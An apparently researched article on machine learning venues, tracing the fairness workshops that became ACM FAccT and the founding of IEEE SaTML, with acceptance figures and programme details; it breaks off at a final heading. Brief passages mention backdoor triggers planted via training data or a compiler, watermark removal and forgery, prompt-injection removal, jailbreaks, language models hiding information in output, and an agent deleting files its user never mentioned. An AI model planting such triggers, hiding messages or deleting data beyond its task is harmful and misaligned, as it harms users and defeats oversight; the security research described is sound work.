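# From Workshop to Standalone Conference: FAccT and the Dedicated Conferences on AI Safety

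## Workshops, main tracks and separate conferences in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, publish most of their work at large annual conferences, mainly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Those who study whether such programs treat people fairly met at workshops alongside these conferences until 2018, when they started their own conference, now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Researchers in machine learning security founded the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has run an annual conference since 2025.

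A workshop and a small conference look much alike, with talks and posters at both. They differ in who decides whether the meeting takes place and in what a paper presented there counts for afterwards.

### Why computer scientists publish at conferences

Computer scientists publish their main work largely at conferences, whereas in most sciences the journal article is the main publication and the conference talk publicises it. The usual explanation is speed. A journal editor can send a paper back for revision several times over a year or more, but conference reviewers have to decide in time for the programme. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gives 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, about twenty weeks later. Habit is another reason, because well-known researchers send their best papers to conferences and everyone else looks for papers there.

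Machine learning also has journals, which review papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS is giving 88 journal papers a place at its 2026 meeting so that they "get increased visibility" (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference accepted 5,290 papers of its own in 2025.

Those 5,290 papers make up the main track, the peer-reviewed papers that a conference publishes in its own proceedings. Hiring and promotion committees in computing tend to treat a main-track paper at a leading conference roughly as a biology department would treat an article in a good journal. In March 2026, Chinese scientific bodies objected to a rule in the NeurIPS handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions, many of them Chinese. The China Computer Federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, and the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would not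 recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. NeurIPS apologised and rewrote the text within days. The threat would have been pointless if NeurIPS papers did not normally count, although this evidence comes from one country and concerns formal evaluations rather than hiring.

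The conferences have become very large. The paper and attendance figures below come from the fact sheets of NeurIPS (2025), ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). NeurIPS does not meet until December 2026, so only its workshop figures are for 2026.

| | Main-track submissions | Accepted papers | In-person attendance | Workshop proposals | Accepted workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 5,290 | about 24,500 (San Diego site) | 454 | 102 |
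| ICML | 24,661 | 6,552 | 20,456 | 247 | 44 |
| ICLR | 19,525 | 5,357 | 7,054 | 122 | 40 |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each accept roughly a quarter of the papers they receive. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) puts the NeurIPS rate at 24.52% and calls that normal. But the conferences have grown. ICLR received 7,922 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, and ICML, which drew 5,019 people in 2018, sold out its general registration this year for the first time.

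### Fairness, security and safety

Fairness researchers study whether a system's decisions harm some groups of people more than others, intentionally or not. A typical paper might compare how often a program that screens job applicants rejects qualified women and equally qualified men.

Security researchers assume an attacker and ask what that attacker could make a system do or reveal. In a typical paper, they might work out how many doctored documents an attacker would have to add to a model's training data to plant a hidden trigger in the model.

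Safety researchers study harm that a system could do without an attacker, because it pursues a goal its makers did not intend or because they cannot supervise everything it can do. A typical paper might test whether an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), when asked to free up disk space, deletes files its user never mentioned.

The boundaries between these research areas are not strict. The first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) took place at NeurIPS in 2014, and most of its agenda concerned discrimination and interpretable classifiers. But the workshop's abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, also includes the question of whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signal it relies on, a problem familiar to security researchers. A workshop in the ICML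 2026 programme draws the line elsewhere, between a safety community, which often studies what a single model can do, and policy researchers, who study what models do across whole populations.

### One paper, two routes

Suppose a doctoral student wants to present her paper on job applicants at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2026. The workshop must be approved before she can submit. Its organisers, at most eight people, had to send the conference a three-page proposal by 6 June. Reviewers assessed the proposal, the conference's workshop chairs made the decision, and the organisers heard the result on 11 July. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, who chair the workshops this year, gives this timetable. It suggests 29 August as the deadline for papers and requires every workshop to notify authors of its decisions by 29 September. A workshop that misses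 the September deadline can lose its free tickets or even its place at the conference.

The student's reviewers come from a committee that the workshop's organisers recruit themselves. Under the guidance, the committee should be large enough to give each paper three reviews without anyone reading more than three papers. Organisers may not give talks at their own workshop or submit papers to it, and their doctoral students may not submit either. This is a normal precaution against conflicts of interest in a big subfield, but in a small, new one, the organisers and their students may be a large share of the people working on the subject, so the workshop probably loses some of its best papers.

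If the reviewers like her work, the student gets a poster and perhaps a short talk, in one room, on one day of seven to nine hours. Her audience is whoever registered for the workshop days and chose that room. The paper is non-archival, which means that it does not appear in any proceedings and she can still publish it formally elsewhere. An archival paper enters the permanent record, and she could not normally publish the same work again. Zamzmi and colleagues make every NeurIPS workshop paper non-archival and let each workshop decide whether to put its papers online.

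This suits unfinished work, but some workshops also accept finished papers. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, a call for papers on how neural networks work internally, invites unpublished drafts, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main track. NeurIPS is stricter and does not want its workshops to present work that has already appeared at another machine learning conference.

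The student can then list the workshop paper on her CV under a separate heading. Research institutes also keep workshop and main-track papers apart. MCML (2026), a German research centre, announced 88 papers at ICML 2026 and split them in the headline into 72 main-track papers and 16 workshop papers. Customs differ in other parts of computing. At ICSE, the main conference in software engineering, the IEEE publishes the workshop papers.

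Now suppose that she sends the paper to a standalone conference on fairness instead. A committee from the field decides to hold the event, usually with the backing of a professional society, and needs no approval from a general conference. The programme committee that reviews her paper is made up of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and may include lawyers or sociologists if the organisers want them. If she chooses archival publication, the paper appears in the proceedings and she can list it as a full conference publication. How much that helps depends on whether the people reading her CV have heard of the conference. Everyone there has come for the subject, so the questions are better, but someone who works on image recognition is unlikely to attend.

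### What a workshop depends on

Conferences approve workshops one year at a time. In 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, or about 22%. ICML accepted 44 of 247, or about 18%, which was lower than its acceptance rate for papers that year. ICLR accepted 40 of 122, or about 33%, and ICLR (2026) reports that each proposal received at least three reviews.

Conferences reject many good workshop proposals for lack of rooms. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe choosing the whole ICML workshop programme themselves, without outside reviewers. They first cut the proposals to about 70, all of which they believed would have made great workshops. They then grouped these by topic, reread them, debated them in several video calls and removed about 26 more, they say partly on "personal taste as scientists". ICML had received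 about 150 proposals the year before.

For a community that wants to meet every year, how a conference treats returning workshops matters more than the odds of acceptance in any one round. NeurIPS says that being part of a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal. ICML tells applicants that a first or second edition is more likely to succeed than a long-running workshop, because it wants to give new people and new themes a chance. Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between a group that had run a workshop before and a new group with the same topic, and decided case by case. A group that built up a workshop can therefore lose it to newcomers even if the topic is accepted again. ICML also gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to make a proposal stand out.

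Some workshop series do survive, and the NeurIPS list for 2026 includes an eighth workshop on robot learning and a sixth on mathematical reasoning. "Agents in the Wild", a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, was selected three times in one year. The first edition, at ICLR 2026, received 235 submissions and was expected to draw 800 people, according to the proposal for the second, at ICML. The third will be in Sydney in December. But agents were the most fashionable subject of the year. At least 60 of the ICML proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, though only a handful of those were accepted. A workshop on a less fashionable subject might not be able to do the same.

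The host conference also sets the date and place. NeurIPS 2026 meets in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Workshop organisers could only state a preference among the three, though nearly all got their first choice. The host controls registration too. This year ICML capped attendance slightly below the legal limit of its venue in Seoul. It said that workshops had a separate cap and were not yet close to it, but that it would reconsider if numbers rose (ICML, 2026).

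*NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, promises each workshop a room, microphones, poster boards, live streaming and five free registrations. Organisers are responsible for speakers' travel and any catering, and some have raised outside money for speakers. For 2027, ICLR offers four free registrations and now asks each proposal to nominate at least one experienced researcher to help review the others, partly to cope with the growing number of proposals.

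### What a standalone conference has to supply

A group that leaves has to arrange all of this itself, starting with someone to sign the contracts. A sponsoring society is a professional body that takes legal and financial responsibility for a conference and usually publishes its proceedings. In computing this is generally the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) or the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), whose digital libraries also make the papers easy to find and cite. A conference can run without a society, as NeurIPS does through its own foundation, but a new conference seldom has the reserves to pay for the venue if few people come.

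A new conference also needs reviewers. NeurIPS used 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, plus 641 people who reviewed papers for ethical problems. When it invited 1,021 reviewers to assess this year's workshop proposals, only 353 agreed. A new conference needs far fewer, but it has to find them in a small field whose members also get requests from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It also needs money from registration fees, sponsors or grants, and attendees willing to pay for one more trip in the year, whereas a workshop can count on the thousands of people already at the host conference.

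Anyone planning such a conference therefore has to decide whether control over its topics, reviewers and calendar is worth the loss of daily contact with the general field. The answer may have changed since the fairness workshops began. In 2014 NeurIPS drew 2,581 people, and a workshop on an unfamiliar subject had a fair chance of being noticed by those who didn't attend it. In 2025 about ten times as many people came. In Sydney this December, 48 workshops will be spread over two days, with about two dozen running at once, and most of the people a fairness or safety workshop would like to reach will be at another workshop.

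## How the fairness workshops became the FAccT conference

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, whose doctorate was in media and communication, ran the first FAT/ML workshop on 12 December 2014 in Montreal, as a one-day event at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. At the start of that year, President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting report warned that decisions based on data could have unintended discriminatory effects, and called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". Hardt and Barocas wrote in their abstract for NeurIPS that the workshop "takes up this call".

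They presented fairness to machine learning researchers as both a constraint on using their programs in practice and a source of new problems, such as how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy. They also hoped for "new research and thinking within machine learning itself", which did not amount to a plan for a separate conference.

In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), mathbabe, one of the panellists, described the day and her delight at seeing people from law, computer science and policy in one room. Michael Tschantz presented an experiment he had done with Anupam Datta. They started browsers with no cookies, treated each as a new user, and varied only the users' gender. The men saw far more advertisements connected with jobs paying over $200,000. These advertisements were for career coaching, and the advertisers may simply have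 thought men were more likely to pay for it.

Sorelle Friedler presented a method that ranks people only within their own group, so a university would compare a woman's percentile among women with a man's percentile among men. A panellist pointed out that this was essentially affirmative action, and approved of it. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed an encrypted record that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with policymakers and civil rights groups in Washington.

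Many of these people kept working on the subject. The post describes the work of ten researchers before it covers the closing panel. Seven of them were chairs or committee members of the first FAT* conference three years later, according to the list of organisers on ACM FAccT's website.

### Where the workshops met

FAT/ML moved between venues, and in 2015 it met at ICML in Lille on 11 July. Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a Slovenian blog post, contains the call for papers and a warning about decision-makers who excuse their decisions by saying "the algorithm made me do it".

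The third edition took place in New York on 18 November 2016, alongside a meeting of the Data Transparency Lab rather than a machine learning conference, according to FAT/ML's *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016). New York University's law school carried the livestream, according to the blog Nuit Blanche (2016). After a fourth edition, FAT/ML (2018) announced that the fifth would return to ICML, in Stockholm.

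Meanwhile, researchers in other branches of computing were starting their own workshops. The Data and Algorithmic Transparency workshop (DAT) took place alongside FAT/ML in New York in 2016. One of its organisers, writing in Princeton CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, described it as the start of a new interdisciplinary community and promised to keep building that community over several years. The workshop's programme committee came from internet measurement, security, computer systems, human-computer interaction, law and media studies.

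In 2017 FATREC met at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to people. The workshop's organisers wanted to draw attention to fairness in their field, as FAT/ML had done in machine learning. Researchers in natural language processing had a workshop called Ethics in NLP. Someone studying discrimination by algorithms could therefore have gone to four small meetings with different hosts, and would probably have met different people at each.

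### The first conference, New York 2018

By August 2017, a group at the University of Amsterdam (2017) had posted a description of a single conference for all of them. Microsoft researcher danah boyd told a mailing list of internet scholars, "After multiple years as a workshop, there's a new conference emerging." It was called FAT*, with the asterisk standing for whatever field a reader might want to add after "fairness, accountability and transparency".

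The organisers divided the papers into six tracks, each with its own chairs, so that people who knew the subject would review each paper. Five tracks covered parts of computing, from theory and security to audits of working systems. The sixth, chaired by boyd and Ryan Calo, covered law, policy and social science. Authors had until 6 October 2017 to submit. They could submit longer versions of papers they had published at workshops, and could keep their papers out of the proceedings if they wanted to send them to a journal.

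A committee of 46 chose 17 papers and 6 tutorials. Michael Veale, who helped with publicity for the second conference, later put the acceptance rate at 25% (Veale, 2018), which would mean that FAT* received about 70 submissions in its first year. The programme chairs edited the papers as volume 81 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, titled *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (Friedler and Wilson, 2018). Two of the 17 papers are only one page long, presumably because their authors wanted to publish the full text elsewhere.

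The conference ran on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. In a press release three weeks earlier, still available on the ACM FAccT site, the organisers said they expected over 450 people and thanked several foundations and companies, including Google and Facebook, for grants. Veale puts attendance at 450. Tickets sold out quickly, and several hundred more people joined a waiting list (Ekstrand and Veale, 2018, *Call for Participation*).

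The organisers worked hard to help the disciplines understand each other. The programme on ACM FAccT's website lists hands-on tutorials and others that explained social questions to computer scientists or technical ones to social scientists. In one, a lawyer from the Legal Aid Society, a statistician and an entrepreneur taught computer scientists about pre-trial detention. In another, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan taught social scientists about 21 definitions of fairness and their politics. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave a keynote on when discrimination is wrong, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork responded.

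The committee gave two best-paper awards. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won the technical award for a paper on how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be fair. The award for technical work with an interdisciplinary side went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues, who had studied a program that helps staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, assess risk. Friedler said that this study, which combined statistics with social context, was the type of work "we hope FAT* continues to encourage".

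### Did fairness research leave NeurIPS and ICML?

FAT* grew out of several workshops. The ACM FAccT page for 2018 lists FAT/ML, FAT/Rec, DAT and Ethics in NLP as workshops on which the conference was building, and the programme reflected that range. One of the five sessions of papers was mainly about recommender systems, and another was about computer vision and language. Fairness researchers leaving the mainstream ML conferences were therefore only part of the story. FAT/ML began at one of those conferences, and Barocas chaired both that workshop and FAT*, but other researchers came from workshops at RecSys, not NeurIPS.

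FAT/ML returned to ICML in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018, five months after the first FAT*. Its organisers asked in particular for work on causal inference, the study of what would change if someone acted differently. They wanted to know, for instance, whether a program could recommend steps that would improve a person's chances, instead of only predicting that those chances were poor.

The workshop and the conference could coexist because FAT/ML took four-page, non-archival papers, while FAT* (later renamed ACM FAccT) took full ones. In its call for the 2019 conference, FAT* welcomed work from non-archival workshops, either unchanged or in a longer version. An author could therefore present an idea at the workshop in Stockholm in July and submit it to FAT* in August.

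NeurIPS also continued to host workshops that covered fairness. Its one-day *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, held in December 2018, covered, among other topics, how different measures of fairness relate and how to choose between them. Another NeurIPS workshop that year, on critiquing and correcting trends in machine learning, later inspired a new kind of session at FAT*.

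So the founders, at least in 2018, added a conference to the workshops without moving everyone out of them. This fits the aim they gave in the 2018 press release, which was to bring a growing technical community together with scholars from social science, public policy and law for "a truly interdisciplinary exchange of ideas". Barocas added that they had built "a vibrant and diverse community" within a few years. The World Science Festival's short biography of him, *Solon Barocas*, describes FAT* as a "stand-alone conference" meant to deal with these issues across computer science.

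Ekstrand and Veale, the publicity chairs of the second conference, came closest to describing a departure. They wrote that FAT* "spins off from the successful FAT/ML workshops and sister workshops in other domains", and that it aimed to connect the subject across many more areas of computing. Ekstrand had also chaired a track at the first conference. None of these people complained about NeurIPS or ICML in their announcements.

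Other motives are plausible but speculative. A waiting list of several hundred suggests that the subject had outgrown a workshop. Younger researchers may have wanted formal publications for their CVs. The organisers may also have been glad to stop applying for a slot every year, though they did not say so. Their return to ICML in July suggests that they had no quarrel with their old hosts.

### The ACM, two new committees and a new name

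The founders ran the first conference without a professional society. The conference joined the ACM for its second meeting, held in Atlanta from 29 to 31 January 2019. Its papers were then published in the ACM's digital library, which covers all of computing, rather than in the machine learning series.

The conference had also grown. A committee of 122 chose 41 papers and 13 tutorials, and the organisers offered more than 80 scholarships, according to Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency*. The number of tracks rose from six to eight, with one for empirical studies such as interviews and experiments. Chouldechova, now a programme chair, said that the conference went beyond the fairness of algorithms to "the full panoply of interactions between humans and intelligent machines".

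Law and social science still shared a single track, next to seven for other kinds of work. The third conference, held in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020, was the first in Europe. Its general chairs, Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo, appointed separate committees to select papers in computer science, in the social sciences and humanities, and in law, so legal scholars could now decide which legal papers to accept.

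In their welcome to the meeting, published in ACM FAT* (2020), Hildebrandt and Castillo described a programme "centered on computer science" with strong contributions from other disciplines. Maya Ganesh, a member of the social science committee, saw a bigger shift. In *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP* (Ganesh, 2019), she told other social scientists that a conference that had been mainly about computer science and law was changing in response to critical scholarship, because fairness needed "more than just a computational tweak". Social science had had a place at FAT* from the beginning, but until then it had shared that place with law and policy.

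The Barcelona organisers also introduced CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), a set of sessions for people and formats that did not suit a research paper. In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020) traces the idea to the 2018 NeurIPS workshop on correcting trends in machine learning. In one session, a panel discussed when engineers and researchers should refuse to build a system. In another, speakers explained that disabled people are hard to represent in training data because disabilities vary enormously and many people choose not to disclose theirs. CRAFT also included a fair for zines, which are small self-published magazines, and a session on discriminatory policing.

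CRAFT ran over two afternoons with no research talks scheduled at the same time. Nobody had to choose between a talk on auctions and a panel of activists, and anyone who had come for the papers could leave. Shin, who had attended all three FAT* conferences, liked the sessions very much. He thought one-way talks were a poor way for such different people to make progress together.

Shin was less happy with the talks. In the conference's third year, the organisers had 69 papers to fit in and scheduled them all one after another in a single room, presumably so that lawyers would hear the computer science and computer scientists would hear the law. But each speaker got only eight minutes, which was little time to explain work to people from other fields, and some computer scientists spent theirs on slides full of equations. Shin also found the time for questions at the closing town hall far too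 short. He suggested inviting more people from the companies that researchers often criticised, so that both sides could work on solutions.

At the 2019 meeting, the organisers announced that they would change the conference's name. Veale (2019) repeated this in the call for the Barcelona meeting, *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, and promised that the new name would be announced separately. The conference became ACM FAccT immediately after the January 2020 meeting, and ACM FAccT's *CFP* (2020) advertised the next one as "formerly ACM FAT*". The organisers kept the words behind the acronym, and presumably changed it so that it would not spell "fat".

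### From 17 papers to 325

The table shows how the conference has grown. The places and dates up to 2025 come from the computer science bibliography dblp's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, and those for 2026 from the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (2026). The two figures marked "about" were calculated from the published acceptance rates, and the 2020 figure of 69 papers was counted from the printed programme. A dash marks a missing figure.

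| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, February 2018 | about 70 | 17 | 25% | 450 |
| Atlanta, January 2019 | — | 41 | — | over 500 expected |
| Barcelona, January 2020 | — | 69 | — | — |
| Online (Toronto), March 2021 | — | — | — | — |
| Seoul, June 2022 | — | — | — | — |
| Chicago, June 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| Rio de Janeiro, June 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% | — |
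| Athens, June 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% | — |
| Montreal, June 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% | — |

In 2026, FAccT received about fourteen times as many submissions as in its first year and accepted about nineteen times as many papers. It is still small compared with the mainstream ML conferences. ICML accepted about twenty times as many papers as FAccT this year.

In 2018 the conference was about as selective as the mainstream ones, and ACM FAccT (2025) reported similar acceptance rates for 2024 and 2025. But the rate rose between Athens and Montreal, as submissions grew by 21% and accepted papers by 49%. At the Athens rate, the Montreal committee would have accepted about 264 papers, 61 fewer than it did.

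ACM FAccT (2025) announced a full round of revision for Montreal. Before that, authors had little chance to fix the problems that reviewers found, and researchers had told the conference that it was turning down papers that could have made strong contributions. The conference considered revision especially important because it is interdisciplinary. A sociologist may well need to explain a method to a computer scientist who has never used it, and a single round of reviews gives her no opportunity to do so.

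Reviewers for the 2026 conference could recommend that a paper be accepted or that its authors revise it. If they recommended revision, the rules in ACM FAccT (2026) called for an area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees several papers) to summarise the main objections in order of importance. The authors then had until a fixed date to revise the paper and could add one page. The reviewers read it again before the final decision.

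The extra acceptances may be papers that the old process would have rejected but that authors were now able to revise. The submissions may also have been better, or the committee more generous. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) describes two other large changes that the programme chairs made in the same year. They moved submissions and reviews to OpenReview, an online platform, and required authors to state how they had used generative AI.

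The organisers are keeping and expanding the revision process for 2027. The new author guide separates major from minor revisions and requires authors to send a rebuttal, a written reply to the reviewers, with the revised paper (ACM FAccT, 2026).

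## SaTML: a conference for machine learning security

Before 2023, researchers in machine learning security could submit to the mainstream ML conferences or to the four main computer security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They had plenty of places to publish, unlike fairness researchers before 2018, but no single place where most of them met.

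Suppose one researcher finds a way to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data of a hospital's model, and another finds a way to train the model so that nobody can tell. The first might well submit to CCS, a security conference, and the second to ICML, a machine learning conference. Security reviewers tend to ask first what an attacker knows, wants and can change, while machine learning reviewers are more likely to ask for a proof or a better score on a standard benchmark.

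In 2020, the organisers of the ICLR workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML* complained that much of the research dealt with mathematically convenient problems that were hard to connect with threats to real systems. Their first example was research on small changes to a model's input. In a typical paper, the attacker may replace an input x, such as a photograph, with any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change, measured in one of several standard ways, is at most a small limit ε. The defender tries to keep the model's answer correct for every such x′. The organisers called this a "toy" problem, though a mostly unsolved one, and asked for work on real targets such as malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants. An attacker trying to get malware past a detector can change the file by any amount, as long as it still runs.

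### The call for a new conference

Nicolas Papernot, who had chaired the ICLR workshop, announced SaTML on a machine learning mailing list on 20 May 2022, less than nine months before it met. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), he hoped it would help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community" for building trustworthy systems. He chaired the programme committee with Patrick McDaniel, his former doctoral supervisor. Papernot already worked in both security and machine learning, as an associate chair of IEEE S&P and an area chair of NeurIPS, according to his biography in Deep Learning Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023).

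Papernot listed eleven topics. Seven were typical security topics, such as new attacks, defences, privacy and forensic analysis (working out afterwards why a system failed). The other four were fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability, so the new conference was open to all three subjects in FAccT's name.

The organisers of the 2020 workshop had already put these subjects together because they thought many of the basic problems could be seen as instability in a model. A security researcher worries that the model's answer will change when an attacker alters a few pixels, and a privacy researcher worries that the model will change noticeably when one person's record is added to the training data. A fairness researcher might worry that a decision will change with the applicant's sex. The comparison is useful because a method for limiting one kind of change may help with another,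 but it leaves out much of what people discuss at FAccT, such as why a hiring program can be stable and still be one that nobody should use.

### Did SaTML grow out of a workshop?

Papernot's workshop is the obvious candidate for SaTML's predecessor. It took place online on 26 April 2020, when ICLR would otherwise have met in Addis Ababa. Carmela Troncoso, one of the organisers, later chaired the second SaTML with Papernot. Florian Tramèr, the workshop's co-chair, helped organise a competition for the fourth. The workshop accepted 16 papers of up to four pages and had no proceedings. It already combined security with ethics, since its invited speakers included Zico Kolter on resistance to attacks and Timnit Gebru on what people who collect training data could learn from archives.

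But Papernot did not mention any earlier workshop in his call. Two years later, according to *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (Wyllie, 2024), he said that the community he and others had begun to build at workshops and at machine learning and security conferences "now has its own home". This suggests that SaTML grew out of several meetings rather than one, and nobody involved seems to have described a particular workshop as its origin. The older ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security did not become SaTML either. It met for the 18th time in October 2025, still alongside CCS (ACM, 2025).

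FAT* grew out of workshops and joined the ACM only for its second meeting, whereas Papernot and McDaniel had the IEEE's support for SaTML from the start. IEEE TCSP's *2023 TCSP Business Meeting* (2023) lists SaTML, along with S&P, among the conferences that the IEEE's Technical Community on Security and Privacy oversees and helps to finance. This meant that researchers could publish in formal IEEE proceedings from the first SaTML, but the conference belonged to a security organisation, and machine learning researchers may have seen it as a security event. FAT* also had an existing audience from its workshops, while most of the researchers SaTML wanted to attract already had other venues. Still, the two conferences were about the same size in their second years, with 41 papers at FAT* and 34 at SaTML, though FAccT has grown much faster since then.

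### Raleigh, Toronto, Copenhagen and Munich

The first SaTML took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023. The next two were in Toronto on 9–11 April 2024 and in Copenhagen on 9–11 April 2025, according to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*. The fourth was in Munich on 23–25 March 2026.

Researchers from the AI company Arthur, who attended the conference in Raleigh, wrote in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) that it focused on "traditional responsible AI topics like fairness and explainability", while also welcoming work on attacks. They noticed many people from industry, including Nvidia and Intuit, and liked that the largest technology companies did not dominate. They had come to present a paper on human values in AI, and had probably paid most attention to similar work. But the proceedings also open with several papers on fairness, as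 dblp's *SaTML 2023* shows. The title of one, "Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction", connects a subject from FAccT with an attack on privacy, which suggests what the founders had in mind.

In Toronto, the 34 papers filled nine sessions of talks and two of posters. Somesh Jha, a security researcher, gave a keynote on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as the work of an AI model. He described several ways to remove them and suggested using them for less ambitious purposes, such as keeping AI-generated material out of future training data. He thought AI companies worried more about forgery than removal. For example, someone could write a defamatory article about himself, add a company's watermark and sue the company. Deborah Raji, known for her work on bias in algorithms, spoke the next day on how to audit AI systems.

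Eleanor Clifford, a doctoral student at Cambridge, presented an attack that would be hard to find by checking a model or its training data. She and her colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a machine, can add a hidden trigger at that stage. A few changed pixels or words then activate it. Clifford advised the audience to accept only compilers that they or someone they trusted had audited.

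The organisers of the Munich conference invited Moritz Hardt, who had helped start FAT/ML in 2014, as one of four keynote speakers (IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The programme chairs were Konrad Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security in Berlin, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University (BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026)). On the first day, all the talks ran one after another in a single room, at twelve or thirteen minutes per paper, so people who had come for privacy also heard about fraud detection. Speakers had more time than the eight minutes that annoyed Shin at FAT* in Barcelona.

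The size of the Munich meeting is less certain. IEEE SaTML's *Program* numbers the posters for accepted submissions from 1 to 123, which would mean more than three times as many papers as in Toronto. But the papers may have received these numbers when they were submitted. The first day had 21 papers, and three equally full days would have 63.

### Still between two fields

SaTML remains small beside the conferences it was meant to connect. NDSS accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions in 2025, after submissions had nearly doubled in a year (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS'25 Statistics*). It accepted 265 papers for 2026. Most are unrelated to machine learning, but they include a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its own rules) that could just as well have gone to SaTML.

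Authors had good reason to send their papers to NDSS or ICML instead of SaTML, since hiring committees already know those conferences. But each author who does so makes SaTML a little less useful to the next one. SaTML's founders could offer a meeting place but could not stop the older conferences from accepting the same work.

A 2025 workshop in Copenhagen on the safety and security of language models invited posters on papers that had appeared at any of 19 conferences or in either of two journals. The list, in ELLIS Unconference's *LLM Safety and Security Workshop* (2025), includes the three mainstream ML conferences, all four of the main security conferences and even some robotics conferences. It leaves out SaTML, which had met in the same city that April. The organisers may simply have listed the biggest conferences they could think of, since FAccT is missing too. Even so, three years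 after SaTML's founding call, some of the researchers it was founded to bring together left it off a long list of places to publish.

### The papers at the 2026 conference

The table puts each of the 21 papers from the first day in Munich in one group, based on the main question in its title and abstract. Papers about an attacker are under attacks and defences, even if the target is a language model. The row for alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intended) and language-model safety covers papers on harm a model might do without an attacker.

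| Group | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 11 | Removing hidden instructions from text before a language model reads it |
| Fairness and interpretability | 4 | Making predictions about people in a network less biased |
| Privacy | 2 | Training a shared model without revealing anyone's data |
| Alignment or language-model safety | 1 | Whether language models can hide information in their own output |
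| Other | 3 | A survey of AI systems that run on blockchains |

About half of the first day's papers are therefore on attacks and defences. The other days may have had a different mix, because conferences usually group talks by theme. In Toronto, for example, most of the work on attacks came on the last day.

Some of these authors did what the 2020 workshop had asked for. François Frankart and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg studied programs that detect fraud on Ethereum, a blockchain. Earlier researchers had let the attacker change the detector's input at will, but a real fraudster can change it only by making valid transactions, which cost money. The team therefore searched for transactions a fraudster could make. Two or three of them were enough to fool one type of detector in 78.4% of attacks, while another type resisted 85.2% of attacks. A bank choosing between the two would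 learn more from this than from a result about arbitrary changes to the input.

Kai Yao and Marc Juarez of the University of Edinburgh studied a problem close to Jha's, testing 14 methods for identifying which AI model made an image. Attacks that removed the identifying traces often had success rates above 80% when the attacker had full access to the method, and above 50% when access was limited. Forging another model's traces was harder. The methods that identified models most accurately were often the easiest to fool.

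Fairness is less prominent in SaTML's list of topics than it was at first. By 2025 the organisers had combined fairness and interpretability into one topic and dropped accountability and transparency, as the call in IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* shows. The 2026 list has eight topics, and fairness and interpretability is one of them. The organisers still accept such papers, and there were four on the first day in Munich. But the fairness papers there were technical, and a sociologist or a lawyer would have found much more to discuss at FAccT.

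### Is SaTML a safety conference?

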